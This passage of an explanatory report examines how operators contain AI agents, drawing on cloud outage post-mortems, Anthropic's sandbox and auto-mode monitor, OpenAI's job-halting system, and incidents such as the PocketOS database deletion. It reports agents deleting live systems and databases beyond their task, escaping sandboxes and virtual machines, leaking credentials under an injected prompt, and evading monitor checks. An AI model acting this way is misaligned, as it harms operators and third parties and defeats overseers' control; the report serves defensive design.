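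*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, although 28 other pairs all exceeded 0.85. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation between two models on the work it will give them, because models from different companies may or may not be independent.

### What a second model gains

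Using different models is still better than using copies of one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.73–0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.37–0.60 when they came from different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

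The gain from adding a second model depends on how the operator combines the two. If the second model takes over when the first is offline, shared errors of judgement hardly matter, and the operator mainly needs the two providers not to go down at the same time. This arrangement keeps the assistant working but doesn't stop a wrong order, because either model can place one alone.

If both models have to agree before the assistant acts, shared errors matter a great deal. Suppose each is wrong on 8% of yes-or-no decisions, with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Both are then wrong on

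0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

of decisions. The second model reduces the errors that get through from 8% to 4.8%, while an independent one would reduce them to 0.6%. The two would also disagree on 6.4% of decisions, which somebody would have to settle. That may be worth the cost for large orders. The figures come from judging written responses, however, and there is less evidence about agents' actions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped agents' failures in 347 test environments and found that agents with related configurations shared more kinds of failure, which at least points the same way.

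Adding more independent models to a panel helps only if they are also accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker, openly available models to the leading ones, the mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But on the same 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

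Models are much more likely to fail together under attack than any test on ordinary questions would suggest, because the attacker chooses the input. Someone who wants to plant an instruction in the workshop's mail can try different wordings on several models and send one that works on all of them.

A person may be a more independent check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and it cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. But Ghanem notes that someone who reads the model's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

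Ghanem also recommends checks that don't use a language model, because they can catch the faults they cover even when a model misses them. A supplier limit of 50 boards per order would block the order for 400 even if every model had misread the email.

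## What cloud outages show about these limits

Cloud providers control the systems they divide up, so their outages show how well zones, cells and quotas contain faults under favourable conditions. The large providers publish reports on their worst failures, and in several recent ones a fault crossed boundaries built to contain it.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, a database service, began to disrupt much of AWS in northern Virginia, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses.

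AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes emptied the directory entry. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in three zones and enter the newest plan in DNS. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it didn't check again. By the time it finished, the Planner had produced many newer plans and a second Enactor had applied the latest, which the slow Enactor overwrote with its old one. The second Enactor was just starting its routine clean-up of plans many generations out of date, so it deleted the old plan even though that plan was now in use. This left an empty record that none of the Enactors could repair.

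AWS runs three Enactors in separate zones so that work can continue if one zone fails. But all three write to the same record, so the separation gave no protection against this fault.

Engineers restored the record by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the effects lasted much longer. EC2, which rents out servers, uses management programs that hold a lease on each physical machine and renew it through DynamoDB. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB came back, and a machine without one can't accept new servers. So many machines then needed leases at once that attempts to establish them timed out. AWS had no procedure for this, but engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines.

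New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers test whether machines respond and stop using those that don't. Because of the delay, some load balancers repeatedly removed healthy machines and restored them when the next test succeeded. The extra work slowed the tests and triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by switching off the failover.

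Some boundaries did hold. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, because they didn't need the control plane. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

The damage stayed mostly in one region. For about an hour and a half, though, some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website in other regions. Over roughly the same period, customers in every region couldn't query Redshift, a data analysis service, with ordinary AWS user credentials, because a defect made Redshift look up those users' groups in Virginia. Customers whose logins were stored in Redshift itself could still query it.

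### A cap on what automation can remove

AWS promised to add a "velocity control" to its load balancers to limit how much capacity each one can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Suppose a load balancer sends traffic to 30 machines, ten in each of three zones, and can remove at most ten. If health checks fail in one zone, it removes that zone's ten machines. If they then fail in a second zone, it keeps using the remaining 20, whether or not the checks are right.

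This limits an automated actor that has valid permissions but wrong information, like the workshop's assistant when it misreads an order. It also protects the customer directly. Unlike EC2's limit on terminations, a cap set as a share of the customer's machines would protect small customers too. The drawback is that the cap also restricts the automation when it is right. If two of the three zones really lost power, the capped load balancer would send half of all requests to dead machines.

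O'Reilly's *Governor*, a chapter of a book on reliable software, describes a Reddit outage in which a program that adjusts the number of servers read an incomplete configuration and shut down nearly all of them.

A more recent case shows how much damage such a cap could prevent. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries and protects other companies' web traffic, and some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a new clean-up task was supposed to delete only the blocks that customers wanted removed. Because its request left out a value, the task received a list of every block and began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half hours.

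Cloudflare's engineers joined the investigation after 17 minutes and needed another 33 to find the task and stop it. If a token bucket had allowed 20 deletions at once and one a minute after that, the task could have withdrawn at most 70 blocks in the same 50 minutes. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker to halt changes that happen "too fast or too broadly". If the breaker stays tripped until a person resets it, the damage stops growing however long the investigation takes. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the faulty task was part of a reliability programme, because it replaced a risky manual job.

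A cap on speed would not have prevented the first step of Amazon's outage, because a single deletion emptied a record. For the same reason, a cap can't protect the workshop's order database from one destructive call. AWS promised separate protections against applying a wrong DNS plan.

### Google's outage of June 2025

Google's outage began in Service Control, a program that enforces limits by checking requests to Google's cloud for authorisation, policy and quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

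On 29 May 2025 Google began releasing code for extra quota checks in Service Control, one region at a time. The rollout caused no failures because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. On 12 June somebody entered such a change with some fields left blank. Google's quotas apply worldwide, so its systems copied the data to every region within seconds. Service Control in each region read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

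The fault required both the code and the data, but only the code had been rolled out in stages. Requests have to pass through Service Control, which makes it a strong enforcement point but also meant that its failure stopped them.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had already built an off switch for the new code, but they needed 40 minutes from the start of the incident to apply it everywhere. Iowa, one of the larger regions, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once. Google posted its first public notice after about an hour because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers' monitoring also failed because it ran on Google Cloud. A workshop whose owner is asleep is unlikely to halt an agent faster than Google's on-call engineers halted this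 fault.

### Cloudflare's outages and its plan

Cloudflare had two similar failures late that year. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes the first, which began with a change to database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries for a file that helps detect bots, which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine in its network. To save memory, the software that handles traffic accepted at most 200 entries, far above the usual 60 or so. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and most traffic recovered only about three hours later. The limit was reasonable, but the software should have rejected the file safely instead of crashing.

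Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The command reached every server within seconds and triggered an old bug, and 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves failed for about 25 minutes. A newer version of the traffic software, written in another programming language, didn't have the bug. Engineers had used the switch before, but never on that type of rule. An operator who relies on an off switch for an agent should test it on every kind of task the agent performs.

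In both cases Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration in stages too. It also acknowledged that security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. During the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed. Similarly, the workshop's owner could be unable to shut off the assistant if doing so requires an emailed code and the mail service is down.

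The work was complete by May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and software reverses them if errors rise. Cloudflare has also split one of its services into separate copies for different groups of customers, much like cells, and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. Staff have backup access to 18 key internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April.

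Cloudflare says these changes would have avoided both outages. That is plausible, because both faults appeared soon after the bad configuration arrived, so a trial on a few machines would probably have revealed them. But staged release doesn't catch a fault that stays hidden for months. Such a fault cut most users of Microsoft's Exchange Online mail service off from their mailboxes in November 2026. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the software change responsible had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

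Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect emerged when planned maintenance coincided with peak North American demand and with traffic that had been moved from another service. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones around the world, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of servers in that part of the network had stopped responding. Cells that don't take over each other's traffic would have kept the failure from spreading this way, although every cell would still have had the defect.

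### Failing open and failing closed

When a check breaks, it can fail open and let every request through, or fail closed and refuse them all. After its June outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open. This is sensible for quotas, because letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour is better than cutting off service for everyone. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and Google didn't distinguish the two in its promise. Failing open on authorisation could let in unauthorised users, which Google presumably doesn't intend.

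Failing open is dangerous for a limit meant to contain an agent, because an agent that goes wrong can also break the limit. An agent stuck in a loop might overload the gateway or crash it with a malformed request, much as the blank fields crashed Service Control. An attacker could make the agent do either. If the gateway then fails open, actions go uncounted and the bound *b* + *rT* on the number of harmful actions no longer holds.

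Cloudflare now prefers a third option, "fail stale", in which its software keeps using the last configuration that worked and fails open or closed only if none is available. The options for the workshop's gateway, which normally allows 50 boards a week, look like this.

| If the check breaks | What happens to the assistant's orders | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | All of them go through | The supplier receives the order for 400 boards |
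| Fail stale | The gateway applies the last rules it could read | A stricter limit set since then has no effect |
| Fail closed | None of them goes through | The workshop runs short of timber unless somebody orders by hand |

Failing stale, which means continuing with the last saved data, works for rules but not for running totals. If the gateway restarts on Thursday with Monday's count, that count omits everything the assistant has ordered since, so the assistant can order that much again. A gateway that has lost its count should treat the budget as spent. Failing closed in this way is usually the better choice for the workshop, because a person can still phone the supplier. However, it can leave a job half finished if the assistant stops after paying for an order but before telling the customers about the new dates.

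Cloudflare's Access product, which checks users' logins before they reach a company's applications, failed closed during Cloudflare's November outage. It showed an error page to people it couldn't authenticate, which locked them out for up to an hour and a half but let none of them in unchecked. Google's shared safety filter for its Gemini models apparently failed closed too. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a faulty configuration change disrupted the filter in February 2026, and that customers of every Gemini model on its cloud saw more errors for almost two hours. An agent that used one Gemini model and kept another in reserve could have lost both.

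Neither policy helps when a check keeps running but gives wrong answers. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account check if it didn't respond. During the October outage, the check returned invalid data instead, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. It would be worse if a check wrongly approved an agent's action, because nobody would get an error message.

An AI agent's operator rarely decides how checks fail in an external system. During Microsoft's November outage, some users may have seen an option to skip the safety check on a link, depending on their organisation's policy. Microsoft was also slower than usual to remove harmful emails after delivery, so an assistant reading an affected mailbox may have had less protection than its operator assumed.

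### A flaw in the boundary between tenants

Outages mostly test whether services stay available, but a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, shows how the separation between tenants can fail. *One Token to rule them all* describes how a token Mollema requested in his own test tenant could have let him act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any other organisation's tenant. It was a kind of token that Microsoft's services used among themselves, and one old interface didn't properly check which tenant it came from. According to The Stack, customers' access policies didn't apply to these tokens.

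According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025 and Microsoft fixed it within three days. Microsoft published a notice that September. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

Microsoft's rule that confines a company's agents to their home directory works only if every service that accepts a token also checks its origin. A customer can't inspect those checks, and a missing check doesn't cause an outage that would reveal it.

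### What the separate parts shared

In all these cases, separate machines depended on a shared control plane, data copied everywhere or a common identity system. AWS had an earlier failure of this kind in Virginia in December 2021. According to AWS (2021), its monitoring, authorisation, internal DNS and part of EC2's control plane all used one internal network.

Even a plain power cut can spread this way. In October 2026, a cable fault and a misconfigured generator controller cut the power to one of Google's three London zones. The other two kept their power, but control planes serving the whole region still called components in the zone without power and waited for replies. Customers' work also moved to the surviving zones faster than those zones could handle, and some failovers failed for lack of capacity.

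Engineers have reasons to share these parts. A worldwide quota needs worldwide data, and a company wants one list of its users. Cloudflare valued instant configuration changes because they let it respond quickly to attackers, though it now says such speed is rarely necessary.

An operator who builds a central limit for agents faces the same choice. Every agent's actions pass through Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared loss account, so a failure there could stop all the agents if the account fails closed, or remove their cap all at once if it fails open. The operator can reduce this risk by changing the account's rules for a few agents at a time, and by keeping smaller limits, independent of the account, at the card issuer and the supplier.

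### Which failures get a report

Incident reports can prove that a boundary can fail, and they often explain how, but they don't show how often boundaries hold. AWS commits to a public summary only after broad and significant customer impact, such as the failure of a large share of control plane requests, or after a total power failure or major network failure. In July 2026 its list had 18 summaries going back to 2011. At least 11 concern northern Virginia, AWS's oldest region. A fault there probably affects more customers, which makes a summary more likely, so the count doesn't prove that the region is less reliable.

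The list had no entry for 2026, although one zone in Virginia overheated that May. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS us-east-1 outage impacting Cloud NGFW Services* (2026) reports an effect on its firewall service, while S&P Global's *Service Disruption Notification* (2026) reports no impact on its energy division. The boundary between zones seems to have worked for S&P Global, but only a customer's status notice records that success.

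This selection can make boundaries seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose boundaries contain 950 of 1,000 faults, and a provider publishes reports on all 50 that spread but on only 19 (2%) of the rest. Boundaries would have failed in 72% of the published cases, although the true failure rate was 5%. Providers do report some smaller incidents. For example, Cloudflare's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* described a misconfiguration in Miami. But to give a success rate, a provider would have to count every fault that tested a boundary, including those that no customer noticed.

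## How agent products are contained today

Developers of AI agents face the same design problem as cloud engineers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company limits the damage its Claude models can do. By then, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better models and safeguards had made failures less likely, but wider access had increased the damage one failure could do.

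Anthropic sells these products and supplied most of the measurements. It also reports several of its own mistakes, which makes the account more useful than ordinary product documentation.

### Three designs

When Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai, it uses a temporary container, a closed-off environment for running programs, on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between a program and the server's operating system. Its files disappear when the session ends, and the code can't reach the user's computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' data apart, much as a cloud provider separates tenants. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files.

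Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which the operating system enforces. Commands in the sandbox can read files but can write only in the project's folder, and by default they can't use the network.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out private keys it had read if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and gain network access if its file access were unlimited. But the sandbox covers only commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's file tools and connections to other services run outside it unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

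Claude Cowork is for office work, and most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic therefore gave it a virtual machine with its own operating system. The virtual machine can open only the folder the user selects, which can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that calls the model out of the virtual machine, but any code the agent runs still runs inside it. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live.

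| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What faulty code can damage | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The files of one session | Services the user has connected |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's machine | The project's folder | File tools and connected services, which run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's machine | The folder the user selected | Connected services |

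The furniture workshop would probably choose something like Cowork. If the owner shares only the folder with this year's orders, the assistant can't damage the tax records on the same computer. But it can still send the mistaken order for 400 boards through the connection to the timber supplier. The virtual machine doesn't block the order, because the owner set up that connection so that the assistant could buy timber.

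### What the figures measure

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to the Anthropic usage data that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. Neither figure measures how many approvals were mistakes.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so people with real data at risk might be more careful. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

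The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can do most things inside it without asking. That figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevents. A session with 50 prompts would have eight, which might keep users in the more attentive early stage. But even at that stage, the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

The third figure, 83%, is for "auto mode", in which a language model checks actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. On 10,000 ordinary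 actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

The check caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic had only 52 such actions from real sessions, of which the check missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later.

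In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. If the workshop's owner told the assistant to "get us ready for spring", a similar check might count that as consent to an order for 400 boards.

A catch rate doesn't cap the damage, because an agent may try more than once. If an agent attempts *n* overeager actions and the check catches each with an independent probability of 83%, the chance that at least one gets through is

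1 − 0.83ⁿ

That is 17% for one action, 53% for four and 84% for ten. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by stopping the agent and calling in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, but this helps only with attempts the check has caught.

### Supervising actions or limiting what is possible

Supervision can apply to any action, wherever its effects occur. Somebody who reads an email before the assistant sends it can correct a wrong delivery date, which no barrier around the workshop's computer can do. The supervisor can also take account of circumstances, such as whether a large timber order makes sense at that time of year.

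Supervision works only if the decision controls the action. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection without preventing the action, unless it is tied to an enforcement point. Auto mode meets this condition because the check runs before the action. Permission prompts meet it too, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

Replacing the person with a model avoids fatigue. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having a tester review those as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than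 the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

Supervision works less well when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that would send credentials out of the company. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from an authorised user, so a check based on what the user wanted gave no grounds for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections could reliably have prevented the leak.

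Containment is useful because it doesn't depend on anybody's attention or intentions. A password that never enters the virtual machine can't leave it, even if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks the agent. But containment also restricts useful work. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the main difficulty as finding the tightest limits that still let the agent complete its task. Anthropic similarly says its sandbox needs new settings for each new capability and loses some isolation whenever a task requires the network.

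Anthropic recommends containing the agent first, then using supervision to reduce how often it misbehaves within those limits. This makes sense for a programming agent, whose worst mistakes often happen on machines the operator can isolate. The workshop has more to lose in other companies' systems, so it depends more on supervision and on the caps those companies offer. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

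The workshop's owner doesn't have to approve every step. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections may reflect taste more than caution, but they suggest that people read plans. The owner might therefore approve one timber plan a week, including the number of boards, and have a gateway block anything beyond it.

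### What an allowed destination permits

Egress control limits where a program can send data outside, usually with a list of approved internet addresses. Claude Cowork had such a list, but data once left through a service on it. The product needed that service, so the filter allowed the traffic as designed. An outside party reported the problem to Anthropic.

Anthropic now treats each entry on the allowlist as a grant of capability, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. An agent that can reach a service may be able to use every function there, and an address filter can only allow or block the service as a whole.

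Suppose the workshop allows connections to its mail provider so that the assistant can read delivery notices. With a full-access login, the assistant can also send mail, forward it automatically or share files with strangers. A list of four approved services with 25 functions each would give the assistant 100 functions.

Anthropic could fix the problem because it owned the service. It added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, which now passes requests to that service only if they belong to the user's own session. The proxy can recognise those sessions because Anthropic issues their credentials. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because the service couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers.

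The workshop can build only part of this for the timber supplier. A gateway could hold the workshop's login and refuse requests that use any other login. But the workshop can't make the supplier issue a separate credential for each session or switch off functions the assistant doesn't need. The workshop would also have to update the gateway whenever the supplier changed its website. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by another company can change after the user has approved it.

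The operator therefore loses control over data once it reaches an allowed destination, where the company that runs the service decides what a request can do. The operator may not learn of a leak afterwards, because the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### Faults and agents that look for gaps

Cloud engineers built cells and shuffle sharding mainly to contain faults, which don't search for a way out as a capable model might. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible routes out and one has been left open by mistake. A fault that takes a route at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the open one, while an agent that tries each in turn is certain to find it within 1,000 attempts.

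An agent can escape a sandbox without having hostile aims. Anthropic has seen Claude models do so to finish a task a user had given them. It expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high.

The objection applies less to the isolation between a cloud provider's tenants, because engineers designed it to withstand hostile customers. Attackers had been testing gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines for years before agents existed. Anthropic reports that these standard layers held in all three of its products and that its own additions failed. These included the original Cowork proxy and the start-up process of Claude Code, which handled some of a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

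This is a good reason to use established isolation software instead of writing new software, but weaker evidence that the established layers will keep containing agents. Anthropic can count only the failures that someone has discovered. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own test agents had escaped hardened virtual machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds to the doubt. It reported that both models broke into a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review, though the models' safeguards were off and no defenders were at work.

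An operator should therefore assume that a capable agent may get through any one layer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. For a small operator, the nearest equivalent is to keep its most valuable assets out of the agent's environment. If the assistant escapes from its virtual machine, it may find the owner's passwords on the computer, but it can't raise the spending limit set by the card issuer unless one of those passwords allows it.

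### Offline training and the 35-second halt

By November 2026 OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This is egress control with no outside destinations allowed. OpenAI can do this because it can build an offline environment for a model to practise in. The workshop's assistant can't work offline, because its job is to deal with other companies.

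OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that a job's model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that whenever a job asks the model for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A cache of earlier permissions causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

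If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the model software refuses all requests that depend on it. Failing closed is sensible here because stopping a research job by mistake mostly wastes time. The system covers research jobs, while OpenAI uses other procedures to shut down the models it offers to customers.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the time to halt. OpenAI's targets from August allow up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the job. Together with the halt, that comes to one hour and 35 seconds, of which the halt takes about 1%. It can take longer in practice. In September, staff needed about two and a half hours after an alert to stop a training run, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI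 agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

Faster detection would therefore help more than a faster switch, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Under Amazon's limit on terminating servers, an agent could destroy at most 1,700 servers in 35 seconds, compared with 73,700 in an hour and 35 seconds. Even a 35-second response would be too slow to stop a single destructive call.

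Halting an agent prevents its next action but can't recall an email, take back a leaked file or cancel an order that another company has accepted. It also may not stop everything the agent has started. A payment request may still be on its way, and a program the agent launched on another machine or a repeat order at the timber supplier can continue without the model. After switching off the assistant, the workshop's owner would have to withdraw its logins, look for anything it had scheduled and ask the supplier to cancel the 400 boards.

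## Agent incidents inside and outside the operator's systems

When an agent does damage in another company's system, the agent's operator may be unable to repair the damage or even see it. Five incidents between August 2025 and July 2026 show who could limit the harm in practice.

| Incident | Where the harm happened | What seems to have limited it | Who controlled that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon's own cloud | The separation between regions | Amazon, the operator |
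| PocketOS, April 2026 | A hosting provider | Backups the provider kept elsewhere | The provider |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An Australian government agency | The portal held no sensitive data | The agency |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Each company's security staff | Each company, in its own systems |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customers' accounts at Salesforce | Withdrawal of the stolen tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce |

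### Amazon's Kiro agent

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025 and encouraged its employees to use it. That December, engineers let Kiro change a live AWS system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises that report, the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

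Amazon blamed user error: a misconfigured role that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers had contacted Amazon about it. The company added in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

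The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper described what the agent did and Amazon described why it was able to do it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but the argument doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment. The accounts disagree mainly about scale. The newspaper's sources described at least two disruptions involving Amazon's AI tools, while Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

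On either account, Amazon's limit on permissions failed, while its regional limit appears to have held. This is weak evidence that the regional boundary works against agents, because nothing suggests that Kiro tried to change anything in another region. If the role also gave access to other regions, an agent with a reason to use that access could have done damage there too.

Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems. It could introduce this rule without anyone else's consent because it runs both the agent and the systems the agent changes.

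### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted that database in nine seconds. The backups turned out to be only partly lost. Jarmak cites this case.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when he still believed that three months of data were gone. Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after it had recovered the data.

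The accounts agree that the agent found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to delete a production volume, the storage that held the live database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane adds that the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. The token was in a file unrelated to the task.

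Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. He wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers several levels of access, down to a single environment within one project, and that this token had the broadest. He conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

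Each seems to be partly right. A token restricted to the test environment should have made it impossible to delete the production database. But the restrictions Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing web addresses in production might still have been able to delete the database. Finer permissions were available only through a login method meant for outside applications.

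Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane reported that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. He said his most recent usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery.

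So the limit that saved the data belonged to the provider, and the operator didn't know it existed. The recovery came too late to prevent much of the harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent's instructions didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and he presented its answer as a confession. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what led to the action. The rule against destructive commands that the agent quoted also refers specifically to Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and not to storage. But Crane is right more broadly that written rules are advisory,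 and that the systems that receive an agent's requests have to enforce the limits.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Railway already had a safeguard that would probably have reduced the incident to a short interruption, but it applied only to deletions made through its website. Customers had 48 hours to undo those deletions before Railway erased the data, while a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to restore the database.

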